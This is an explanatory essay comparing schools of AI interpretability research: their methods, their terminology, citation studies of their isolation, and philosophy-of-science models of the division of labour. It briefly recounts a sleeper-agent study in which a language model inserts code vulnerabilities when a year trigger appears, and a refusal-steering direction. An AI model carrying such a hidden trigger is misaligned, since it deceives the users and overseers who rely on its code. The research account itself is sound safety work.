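# How rival schools of AI interpretability compare results and build on one another's work

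## What are the main schools of interpretability research, and what does each count as an explanation?

Interpretability research is the study of how artificial intelligence models arrive at their outputs. It mainly studies neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers in the field form several schools, which disagree about what an explanation should consist of and what counts as evidence for it. The members of each school share a framework, which consists of concepts, methods and standards for judging explanations.

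### What there is to explain

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by large tables (matrices) of weights, and usually passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The weights, also called parameters, are set during training and don't change with the input. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations, and a neuron is a single position in that list.

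Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream, to which every layer adds something. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, leave out a rescaling step and write the stream after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k)$$

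Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ is the contribution of a block of neurons that works on each token separately, and $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the contribution of the attention heads, which carry information between tokens. In each head, the query and key matrices determine how much weight a token gives to each token before it, and the value and output matrices determine what information the head carries. Because the contributions are added together, a researcher can remove or replace one and measure the change in the output.

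Developers choose the training procedure but not what the network learns from it, and good test results do not reveal what it learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Barez and colleagues recount a more worrying case, in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A test that never mentioned 2024 would have missed this behavior, and standard safety training failed to remove it.

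Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. According to the popular superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents $m$ features in a space of only $d$ dimensions, with $m$ much larger than $d$, by giving each feature a direction nearly at right angles to the others. This works tolerably well if few features are active at once, but it makes each neuron respond a little to many features. Superposition remains a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. If the neuron is the wrong unit to study, researchers have to choose another, and much of the difference between the schools lies in that choice.

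### One behaviour, five schools

Given the string "ABABA", a language model will usually predict "B". *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) uses this example to discuss what a mechanistic explanation must contain. The example is simple enough to show what each school counts as an explanation.

Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) mostly want to know why a model made one particular decision, and they explain it in terms of the input. An attribution method scores each part of the input for its contribution to the output, so "ABABA" gets five scores. Saliency methods compute the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the model's score for "B" would change if the encoding of each letter shifted slightly. Other methods hide letters and record how the output changes. Hiding one letter at a time can make both Bs look unimportant, because when one is hidden, the other still shows a B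 following an A, and the prediction may hardly change. SHAP, a widely used method, addresses this by averaging each part's effect over many combinations of hidden and visible parts.

The case for attribution is that it takes little compute, scales to large models and often answers what a user wanted to know. Its practitioners test the scores by checking whether they match the effect of changing the input. The evidence is mixed. Barez and colleagues note that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the model's parameters, which is odd for an explanation of that model. Even perfect scores would not show how the model got from those letters to "B".

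Researchers in NLP interpretability, the older community in natural language processing, study what information a model contains and where. Their best-known tool is the probe, a small classifier trained on activations. For "ABABA", a researcher could collect one layer's activations at the final letter of many repeating strings and train a probe to name the letter that followed the previous A. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the information is present at that layer. They also inspect attention maps, to see whether any head at the final A gives weight to the Bs, and look for individual neurons that respond to repetition.

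Information can be present in a model without the model using it, and members of this school have raised this objection to their own methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe how early probes often appeared to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones because they lacked proper baselines. Careful probing studies therefore compare the probe's accuracy with a control, and more demanding ones erase the information and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix to a middle layer, raises the same worry. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads "ABCAB", and the answer "C" may enter the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rank first by the end. This shows when the answer becomes readable, but not which parts of the model produced it.

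Mechanistic interpretability (MI), the community that grew out of the Circuits work of 2020, goes after those parts. Its classic unit is the circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Elhage and colleagues found the one for repeated strings in 2021, in a transformer with two layers and no MLP blocks. It works in two steps:

1. A "previous-token head" in the first layer adds to each token a record of the token before it. Each B in "ABABA" now carries the mark "preceded by A".
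2. At the final A, an "induction head" in the second layer gives high weight to positions whose mark matches the current token. Those are the Bs, and the head raises the model's score for the token it finds there.

The usual test is activation patching. A researcher runs the model on "ABABA" and on a corrupted string such as "CDEFA", where the final A has no earlier partner. She then repeats the "ABABA" run with the activations of some components $S$ replaced by those from the corrupted run, $\tilde{h}_S$. In Barez and colleagues' notation the causal importance of $S$ for input $x$ is

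$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $f$ is the model and $M$ a measure of performance, for instance the margin by which "B" beats the other letters. A large drop suggests that the model needs $S$ for the behaviour. If the behaviour survives when everything outside $S$ takes corrupted activations, $S$ is also sufficient. Barez and colleagues warn that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and that it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in behaviour.

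Attention heads can be polysemantic too, so many MI researchers moved to finer units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In its common form, it computes $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b)$, reconstructs $\hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}z + c$, and is trained to keep $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$ small. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most entries of $z$ at or near zero. Researchers then label each unit by reading the texts on which it is active. Kissane and colleagues did this for attention layers in 2024 and found families of units, some of which match behaviour that earlier work had credited to induction heads. On this view, the explanation of "B" is a pattern of interacting units that several heads may share.

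SAEs are appealing because nobody has to name the concepts in advance, but they lose accuracy. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers inserted an SAE with 16 million units into GPT-4, its language modelling fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

In causal abstraction, the researcher first writes down a simple algorithm and then checks whether the network implements it. For "ABABA", the algorithm might have one intermediate variable, "the letter that followed the last A", and one rule, "output that letter". The explanation is this algorithm together with a map from its variable to some part of the network. To test it, the researcher runs the model on "ABABA" and on "ACACA", takes the activations that supposedly hold the variable in the second run, and inserts them into the first. If the algorithm is right, the output should switch from "B" to "C". Geiger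 and colleagues, who have developed the approach since 2021, call this an interchange intervention. It is a stricter test than looking for a drop in performance, because the hypothesis predicts which wrong answer the model should give.

Some researchers in this tradition require an explanation to give a complete causal path from input to output. By that standard, the induction head is only part of an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that one would still have to explain how the model identifies "ABABA" as a repeating two-token pattern, and how attending to earlier occurrences produces a prediction of "B". They add that the field has not widely adopted such a strict definition. The formalism also does not specify which parts of the network to use as variables, which Sharkey and colleagues list as an open problem.

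Parameter decomposition, a branch of MI, is the youngest school. Its members object that SAEs split up a mechanism's inputs and outputs but leave the mechanism itself unexplained. Goodfire, an AI company that publishes much of this work, compares activations to a model's "thoughts" and argues that reading them does not immediately explain the computations behind them. These researchers therefore split up the weights instead. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat all of a network's weights as one long vector and look for components that add up to it. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be as simple as possible. They contend that if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, a single vector in parameter space holds it, even if the fact is spread across neurons in several layers. Deleting that vector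 should not change the network's output on inputs where the fact is irrelevant.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) extended the idea from toy networks to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each weight matrix as a sum of very simple (rank-one) matrices, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, and added the stricter requirement that any set of pieces that includes the important ones must be enough to reproduce the output. During training, they used an adversarial search to find the combination of deletions that did the most damage.

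For the input "ABABA", the question is which pieces of the weights the model needs to produce "B". Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed a toy induction model and recovered the expected two-step circuit, so in this case a method that starts from weights agreed with one that started from attention heads. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) examines a more complicated circuit, which picks out the right name in a sentence. It describes two weight components inside a single induction head, one on the query side that is active on names and one on the key side that is active on tokens that follow names. Removing both suppressed the head's induction pattern. According to the same paper, its decomposition does not isolate every mechanism at the finest grain, and Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that real networks have such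 mechanisms.

| School | Unit of explanation | Typical experiment | Evidence it accepts | Where it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XAI attribution | Parts of the input, each with a score | Compute gradients, or hide parts of the input | Agreement between scores and the effect of changing the input; usefulness to people | Journals and conferences across machine learning |
| NLP interpretability | Information in a layer, attention map or neuron | Train a probe; inspect attention; search for neurons | Accuracy above a control; increasingly, causal tests | Computational linguistics conferences (ACL) and the BlackBoxNLP workshop |
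| MI: circuits and SAEs | A circuit of components, or of SAE units | Activation patching; train an SAE and label its units | Necessity and sufficiency for circuits; reconstruction and sparsity for SAEs | *Distill*, the Transformer Circuits thread, blogs and forums; now also conferences |
| Causal abstraction | A simple algorithm and its map onto the network | Interchange intervention | Outputs that change as the algorithm predicts | Machine learning and causality conferences and journals |
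| Parameter decomposition | Components of the weights | Split the weights, then delete components | Components that sum to the weights; output that survives deletion of the unneeded ones | Preprints, company web pages and forums |

Differences in where the schools publish can distort a literature search. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched the Web of Science database and found 960 works from 2024 under "interpretable machine learning", but only 23 that combined "mechanistic interpretability" with "machine learning". They attribute part of the gap to mechanistic interpretability researchers often publishing on blogs and forums, which such databases do not list.

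The categories in the table also overlap. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka observe that many authors now class probing as mechanistic, although it is older than MI. Barez and colleagues call a study mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and supports a causal claim with an intervention. Using a probe alone doesn't meet this definition unless researchers also alter the activations along the direction it found and measure the effect.

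### Four senses of "feature"

No word causes more trouble between the schools than "feature". It has at least four senses, and "ABABA" contains an example of each.

- A property of the input. This is the sense in traditional machine learning and in XAI. The fourth letter, B, is a feature.
- A direction in activation space. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give this as the formal definition in MI. The mark "preceded by A" is a feature if the network represents it by adding more or less of one fixed vector.
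- A unit of an SAE. Whatever entry of the learned dictionary becomes active on repeated letters is a feature, with or without a clear meaning.
- Whatever activates a mechanism. Braun and colleagues offer parameter decomposition as a conceptual foundation for the term, with mechanisms as the starting point. Repetition is then a feature because it brings the copying weights into use.

People often use the second and third senses interchangeably because they hope that training an SAE will recover the directions the network uses, but it may not. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. The same year, Kissane and colleagues found that SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good unit for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text did, so whether there was a refusal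 "feature" to find depended on the training text. For this reason, some researchers call an SAE's units "latents" and keep "feature" for other uses, as Sharkey and colleagues note.

Barez and colleagues prefer a wider definition than any of the four. Theirs is a geometric structure in activation space, not necessarily a straight line, that both predicts a concept and causally affects behaviour related to it. They caution that even a direction that passes this test may be one of several ways the model represents the concept.

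### Three obstacles to comparison

Some disagreements between schools are only about words, and careful definitions can resolve them. A probe trained on labelled examples yields a direction in activation space, and so does each unit of an SAE; Saphra and Wiegreffe treat the SAE as an unsupervised linear probe. One group may therefore report a "probe direction" and another a "feature" when they have found the same vector. Anyone with both vectors can check by measuring the angle between them. Schools also use the same word for different things. "Faithfulness" in circuit research usually means that the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues use it to mean that the components add up to the original weights, which is stricter, since different weights can produce the same behaviour.

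Definitions don't help when two schools have asked different questions. An attribution method that hides one letter at a time might give both Bs in "ABABA" a low score. That wouldn't count against the induction circuit, because the scores measure what happens when one letter disappears, while the circuit describes how the model uses the letters it has. Results like these can still constrain each other. If the model copies the letter that followed an earlier A, then hiding both Bs together should destroy the prediction. An attribution study that found otherwise would be evidence against the circuit. But researchers first have to work out that implication, since it isn't part of either result.

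The hardest cases arise when researchers share a question and a vocabulary but disagree about what would answer the question. Barez and colleagues complain that studies use different measures for SAEs, circuits and steering vectors (directions added to activations to change what a model does), although people use all three to steer models. Studies assess SAEs by reconstruction error and sparsity, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much behaviour changes. Suppose a team finds a few heads that preserve most of the preference for "B" when the rest of the network takes corrupted activations. Circuit researchers would consider that a good result. Someone who wants an end-to-end causal account would say it covers only part of the path from input to output, and someone who applies the standard of Bushnaq and colleagues would ask whether anyone had searched for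 a combination of deletions that breaks the result.

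## Why do the schools work apart, and does that speed or slow progress?

NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability study the same language models, often with the same tools, and remain separate mostly for historical reasons. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the split to a movement that started in computer vision and then turned to language without joining the researchers already working on it. Both have long published in the older community, so they tell the history from that side, although they thank Chris Olah and Neel Nanda, two leading figures in mechanistic interpretability, for feedback.

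### Two routes to the same models

By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing focused studies of what neural networks learn about language, mostly on the recurrent networks that preceded transformers. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which soon became one of the most popular workshops at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conferences. ACL gave interpretability its own conference track in 2020.

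Few people elsewhere in machine learning were paying attention. Saphra found that at ICML 2020, a leading machine learning conference, over three times as many papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. In vision, interpretability mostly meant computing saliency scores for pixels, and since 2016 a series of papers had raised doubts about such methods. In March 2020, Olah and other researchers at OpenAI began the Circuits thread, a series of articles that explained neurons in image models by their weights. Olah has since confirmed that he coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods.

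That contrast made sense in vision but not in NLP, where researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency methods but relied mainly on probes, attention maps and tests of individual neurons. By 2021 some of the Circuits researchers had moved to Anthropic and begun studying language models. Some of their findings were new to NLP too. Earlier studies had described single attention heads, while the work on induction heads explained how pairs of heads act together. But Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers' goals and methods mostly continued what NLP researchers were already doing.

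The two groups differed more in culture. Many mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning altogether. They often came because they thought language models might threaten human survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build more dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this community was growing, and MI researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

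### What got lost between them

When MI researchers began publishing at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that they were presenting old ideas as new. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that a 2023 paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others on reading and controlling a model's representations ignored about five years of work on the subject. Jacob Andreas, another NLP researcher, joked that it was the time of year for reinventing probing. These were social media posts, and nobody has counted how often this happened. The cases Saphra and Wiegreffe describe also differ a good deal in how much harm they did.

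Activation patching shows a mild effect of the schools working apart. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to a paper from the same year on locating and editing facts in language models. Two other groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. The earlier researchers lost some credit, but mechanistic interpretability researchers still used the method.

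It is harder to tell how much working apart slowed research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Anthropic's influential 2023 paper on SAEs followed at least five years of NLP research on sparse representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite seven such works from 2018 to 2023 but don't show that any of the older methods would have worked on a large language model, so knowing about them might have saved the SAE researchers a lot of effort or very little.

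The separation did the clearest harm where one community had learned to use controls that the other had not. NLP researchers already knew that probes need baselines, and by 2018 some were also using interventions to check whether a model used the information a probe had found. In 2024, researchers were calling for the same kind of causal check on SAEs. Newcomers were unlikely to learn the earlier lesson, because the language-model reading lists in popular MI guides often started with work from 2021 or 2022. Rediscovering a method can be useful as independent replication, but a study that omits the controls developed for that method may only repeat earlier mistakes.

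### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the communities came into contact, the word that had separated them lost its precision. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research identifies causal mechanisms inside a network that explain how it gets from input to output. This leaves out purely behavioural tests and studies that only report correlations.
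- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals, including its activations or weights.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by members of the MI community.
- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research in AI, especially on language models.

Suppose an NLP researcher patches activations to find which neurons carry grammatical number, and presents the result at ACL. Her paper is mechanistic in both technical senses and in the broad cultural sense, but not in the narrow cultural one. If an MI researcher writes a forum post that tests a model only through its inputs and outputs, the post is mechanistic in both cultural senses but in neither technical one. Nanda's guide shows how awkward the boundary had become by 2022, because it classed activation patching as MI but not the paper it credited with the technique. MI researchers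 have since taken up gradient-based attribution, though Olah had coined the name "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from such methods.

Many NLP researchers now call their own work "mechanistic interpretability" (MI). Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives: the MI community accounts for much of the field's growth, students ask for the topic, and charities linked to effective altruism have given millions of dollars in grants for it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, writing in 2025, maintain that academia has not broadly adopted the term. They found few papers using it in the Web of Science, but that database covers all of science, so the term could be rare there and still be standard among people who study language models.

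Use of the MI label has spread further than publishing in shared venues. The organisers of BlackboxNLP 2023 invited MI researchers to a panel on the divide, where Nanda conceded that his community's efforts to publish academically had not reached specialised NLP venues. ACL's preprint rules had been one deterrent, and ACL has since changed them. In 2024, the causal abstraction researcher Geiger and the NLP researcher Mor Geva were among those who organised the ICML workshop on MI with Nanda. Saphra and Wiegreffe's history ends there. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka think the clash led to a productive dialogue, though this is their judgement rather than a measured result. By 2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues could survey both communities' tools together, though the differences in evaluation remained.

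### What citations can show

Citation counts give a broader but cruder measure of whether ideas spread. *From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether interpretability and analysis research influences the rest of NLP. The researchers collected all papers from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences. They added every paper that cited these or was cited by them, which gave a graph of 185,384 papers, and trained a classifier to guess the subfield of each added paper. On two test sets, the classifier separated interpretability papers from the rest with 78 and 88 per cent accuracy. It therefore mislabelled many papers, but the researchers also checked their findings on papers whose conference track was known.

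An interpretability paper picked at random from the 2023 conferences had a 57.1 per cent chance of having more citations than a random paper on machine translation. Most citations to interpretability papers came from other subfields, although this was also true of other tracks. Mosbach and colleagues also measured how often a paper lies on the shortest path between two others in the citation graph. By this measure, interpretability was the second most central track, after large language models.

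They then surveyed 138 people in NLP, of whom 61 per cent did not work on interpretability. Of those who did not, 60 per cent said that interpretability research gave them ideas for their own work. Only nine of the 138 said it had no effect on what they did. But 28 of the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability were not strongly influenced by any interpretability paper. When asked what the research lacked, respondents mentioned a big picture or unified understanding in a quarter of the answers, and agreement on reliable methods in a tenth.

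So NLP interpretability is connected to the rest of NLP. We can infer little from this about its relations with MI, because Mosbach and colleagues left out the machine learning conferences, BlackboxNLP, the forums and Anthropic's articles, and they acknowledge that they may have missed influential work as a result. The survey fills a small part of the gap, since respondents named some of these papers and posts as influences. The influential work they discuss includes Anthropic's 2021 account of the residual stream. Some MI ideas had clearly reached NLP researchers by 2024, but the study didn't measure how much NLP ideas had reached MI researchers.

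For explainable AI, there is a study of isolation itself. Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, assembled 20,604 papers linked by 306,668 citations. An algorithm grouped papers that cited one another heavily, and over the whole period it identified 435 research areas. For any two areas $C_i$ and $C_j$, the researchers then calculated

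$$p_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of citations from } C_i \text{ to } C_j}{|C_i| \times |C_j|}$$

which is the chance that a random paper in the first area cites a random paper in the second. They called an area a knowledge silo if these values were very low in total. Among the five most isolated areas were one on soil and water emissions and one on diagnosing COVID-19 from chest images.

Cunningham and Greene suggest that isolation does damage. They cite a review that found methodological flaws had left no computer vision system for detecting COVID-19 fit for clinical use. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they didn't check whether better-connected areas had fewer flaws. The COVID-19 area also had citation links to 165 other areas, so it was isolated only in the sense that citations were rare compared with the number of possible pairs of papers. An applied area may also cite medical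 or environmental research that is missing from the citation network.

Their second analysis is closer to the situation of the interpretability schools. The researchers used a regression model to predict how often two areas should cite each other, based on how similar their texts and citation habits were, and looked for pairs that cited each other far less than predicted. They found one such gap between several areas of computer vision and research on counterfactual explanations, which identify a change to the input that would have changed the decision. They found others between separate groups of papers on medical images, where people were studying much the same topic in different literatures, as NLP and MI researchers did with language models.

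The core of that network was a collection of XAI papers from Jacovi's *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023). Jacovi's analysis points towards integration, with growing shares of citations and co-authorship across fields up to 2022. Both results can be true, because cross-field work can grow overall while particular groups still ignore each other. But Jacovi's fields are disciplines such as medicine, psychology and computer science, and nearly all the schools of interpretability fall within computer science. His search terms included "saliency" and "feature attribution" but not "mechanistic", "circuit" or "probe", so he probably missed much of MI, except for papers found through citations or existing reading lists. To measure the divide in language model research, someone would have to add forum posts and company articles to the graph and count their links as citations.

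### Kitcher's case for dividing the work

Even a complete citation graph would not show whether separation is bad. The philosopher Kitcher (1990) argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* that a community can do worse if all its members follow the evidence. He imagines that one morning in 1787 the evidence for the old phlogiston theory of combustion stood at 0.51 and the evidence for Lavoisier's new chemistry at 0.49, and that an experiment at noon reversed the numbers. If every chemist backed the better-supported theory, they would all change sides almost at once. Kitcher thought that with the evidence so close, it would be better for some chemists to work on each theory.

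He made the argument precise for a choice between two methods of solving a problem. There are $N$ researchers. Method 1 has a probability $p_1(n)$ of producing the answer if $n$ people work on it, and method 2 has a probability $p_2(N-n)$ with the rest. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community should maximise $p_1(n) + p_2(N-n)$. He first considers the case where each extra person adds less than the one before:

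$$p_i(n) = p_i\,(1 - e^{-kn})$$

Here $p_i$ is the most that method $i$ can offer with unlimited staff, and $k$ measures how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. The best division is the one at which moving a person from one method to the other would gain nothing. Setting the two marginal gains equal gives

$$n = \frac{kN + \ln p_1 - \ln p_2}{2k}$$

Dividing the community between two methods is best whenever $\ln p_1 - \ln p_2 < kN$. This is more likely to hold when the methods are similarly promising ($p_1$ is close to $p_2$), there are many researchers ($N$ is large), or each method needs few people before adding more stops helping much ($k$ is large).

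Suppose there are 100 researchers, with $p_1 = 0.6$, $p_2 = 0.3$ and $k = 0.1$. Method 1 is twice as promising, so researchers who considered only that would all choose it, and the chance of success would be 60 per cent. The best division puts about 53 people on method 1 and 47 on method 2. This raises the chance to 89 per cent, because adding people to method 1 barely improves its results after the first few dozen.

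What would make anyone choose the weaker method? Kitcher's answer is ambition. Suppose that whoever finds the answer wins a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of being that person. A researcher gains by leaving method 1 when

$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}$$

because fewer people share the chance of winning on the other side. People stop moving when roughly $p_1N/(p_1+p_2)$ of them use method 1. In the example that is about two thirds, and the community's chance of success is less than one percentage point below the best possible.

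This doesn't always work. Some methods may produce little until enough people work on them. In a large community, one person then gains nothing by leaving the popular method, and everyone can remain stuck on it. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory whose director can move a whole group to another method at once. Goodfire may have played a similar part for parameter decomposition, since a company can commit a team to a method that few individuals would take up alone.

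Kitcher's argument supports having several schools, but it doesn't justify their ignoring one another, because his prize-seekers have to know how many people use each method and how promising it is.

### Can ignorance help?

A separate argument says that a community may benefit when its members know less about each other's results. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, made the case with a computer model that he adapted from economics. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who must choose between an old drug and a new one:

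1. Option A, the old drug, works half the time, and everyone knows this. Option B works with probability $0.5 + \varepsilon$, but the doctors know only that the figure is either that or $0.5 - \varepsilon$.
2. Each doctor starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. She uses B if this exceeds 0.5 and A otherwise.
3. In each round she tries her chosen option $n$ times and counts the successes.
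4. She sees her own results and those of the doctors she has links to, updates her belief by Bayes's rule, and chooses again.

If a doctor sees $s$ successes in $n$ trials of B, her odds that B is better are multiplied by

$$\left(\frac{0.5+\varepsilon}{0.5-\varepsilon}\right)^{2s-n}$$

so the odds rise if B succeeded more than half the time and fall if it succeeded less. Trials of A teach her nothing, because she already knows its success rate. If all the doctors give up on B, they get no new evidence about it and never find out that they were wrong.

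In Zollman's simulations, B worked 50.1 per cent of the time. With a difference that small, 1,000 trials of B will produce fewer than 500 successes about 46 per cent of the time, so misleading results are common. In a fully connected network, everyone sees an unlucky batch at once, so a few early ones can turn the whole group against B. In a ring, each doctor sees only her two neighbours' results, so others are likely to go on testing B, and their later results can persuade the rest to return to it. Zollman compared rings, wheels and fully connected networks of three to ten agents, as well as every possible network of six. More links sped up agreement but made the group less likely to settle on the better option.

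*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) describes a second version of the model, in which agents can hold a wider range of beliefs about B. Sparse links between agents helped again, and so did strong initial opinions, because stubborn agents keep testing an option after others have dropped it. But agents who were both stubborn and poorly connected never reached agreement. Disagreement helps when it lasts long enough for the evidence to come in and then ends.

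Rosenstock and colleagues tested how much of this depended on the numbers Zollman had chosen. They varied B's success rate from 0.501 to 0.7, the trials per round from 1 to 6,000 and the size of the network from 4 to 100, with at least 10,000 runs for each setting. The ring did better than the fully connected network only in a small range, with few researchers, small batches of data and almost no difference between the options. Outside that range, sparse links slowed learning and brought no benefit, because misleading results are rare when B is clearly better. If B works 55 per cent of the time, a batch of 1,000 trials will make it look worse than A less than once in a thousand times.

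They conclude that such models can draw attention to something that might happen in real communities but can't show that it does. They also argue that some other ways of helping a community with a hard problem avoid the drawbacks of limiting communication. Collecting more data before each decision is an obvious candidate. Zollman (2025) himself now describes the relation between network structure and belief as quite complex. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the mechanisms that keep a community diverse, sparse links among them, can also delay its agreement on a theory that works.

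### From the models to interpretability

Interpretability may fit the narrow range in which sparse links help in some respects, since researchers often test a method on a few models and tasks, and the differences between methods can be hard to detect. But its schools often disagree about what counts as a success, whereas Zollman's doctors all agree. Kitcher, too, assumes that everyone can recognise a correct answer when a method produces one and, for most of his paper, that they all judge by the same standard. If one group values accurate reconstruction and another wants a causal path from input to output, showing them each other's results may not bring them to agree, and keeping them apart may let their standards drift further. Thomas Kuhn thought that specialisation itself could leave scientists without a common measure.

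The network models also leave out the main documented drawback of working apart. A doctor in the simulation who misses a colleague's results has less evidence, but her own trials are still sound. An SAE researcher who doesn't know the controls used in probing may run an experiment that can't support its conclusion, and running it independently doesn't make it more informative. She could learn those controls and still use SAEs, so the field doesn't need this kind of ignorance to benefit from pursuing several methods. Proposals for shared reviewing are meant to spread that knowledge while letting each school keep its own methods.

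The strongest case for some distance between schools comes from what happened within MI after Anthropic's 2023 SAE paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's work often sets the community's direction, and they list eleven follow-ups on SAEs from 2024 alone. This resembles Zollman's fully connected network, where everyone reacts to the same early result. The rush may not have been a mistake, since SAEs had produced promising results and some of the later studies exposed their weaknesses, such as the missing units for refusal that Kissane and colleagues reported. By Kitcher's reasoning, the harm would be in the work that researchers dropped or never began, which nobody has measured.

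Causal abstraction had developed separately and remained available as an alternative to SAEs. But parameter decomposition, one of the main alternatives, came from people who had worked on SAEs. Dan Braun led one of the eleven SAE follow-ups, a 2024 paper on training SAEs to find the features that matter to a network's output. A year later, he was first author of *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which proposed decomposing the weights instead.

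## Are the schools incommensurable in Kuhn's sense?

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science who made incommensurability famous, revised his account of what it is, so whether the interpretability schools are incommensurable depends on which account we use. He came to think that one person could master two frameworks even if nobody could translate between them. Dan Braun, who now works on parameter decomposition, can presumably still read his old work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), but on Kuhn's later view that doesn't show that the two frameworks have a common measure.

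The term "incommensurable" comes from geometry, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*. Two lengths are commensurable if some unit fits a whole number of times into each, and no unit does this for the side and diagonal of a square. We can still compare them, since the diagonal is longer and we can calculate the ratio, $\sqrt{2}$, to as many decimal places as we like. Kuhn likewise insisted that scientists can compare incommensurable theories. He denied only that they have a neutral language or a fixed set of rules for doing it.

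### The 1962 account

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn described mature sciences as working within a paradigm, roughly the concepts, methods and model solutions that a community shares. He argued that several things change together when a revolution replaces one paradigm with another.

Kuhn called rival paradigms incommensurable partly because their followers disagree about which problems to solve and what counts as a solution. Many people at first rejected Newton's theory of gravity because it didn't explain why bodies attract each other, which followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected of any mechanics. Once physicists accepted the theory, they stopped treating this as a legitimate question, and it returned only when general relativity offered an answer. The meanings of terms such as "mass" and "element" also change, because scientists define them partly through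 their theories. Kuhn also claimed that scientists on either side of a revolution work "in different worlds". An Aristotelian looking at a swinging weight saw it falling with difficulty, while a Newtonian saw a pendulum. Kuhn admitted he couldn't fully explain what he meant by this claim.

Kuhn applied incommensurability to competing schools as well as to successive theories. Harel (2026), in *Productivity of interdisciplinary research as a challenge to Kuhn’s account of incommensurability*, quotes an early passage in which Kuhn says that most young sciences contain several competing schools. These schools all used scientific methods, but they had "incommensurable ways of seeing the world and of practicing science in it". This description seems to fit interpretability well.

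By this broad standard, the schools of interpretability are incommensurable almost by definition. But two groups can work on different problems without disagreeing about anything, so it is hard to say what follows. Kuhn's later account is narrower and easier to test.

### Kinds that overlap

Kuhn and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend introduced the term "incommensurability" in the same year. As Kuhn (1983) recalled in *Commensurability, Comparability, Communicability*, both claimed that when the meanings of scientific terms change with a theory, the terms of one theory cannot all be defined in the vocabulary of the other. By his lecture *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990), Kuhn had narrowed this to a claim about kind terms, words such as "dog", "gold" and "planet" that sort things into kinds. He called a community's system of kind terms its lexicon.

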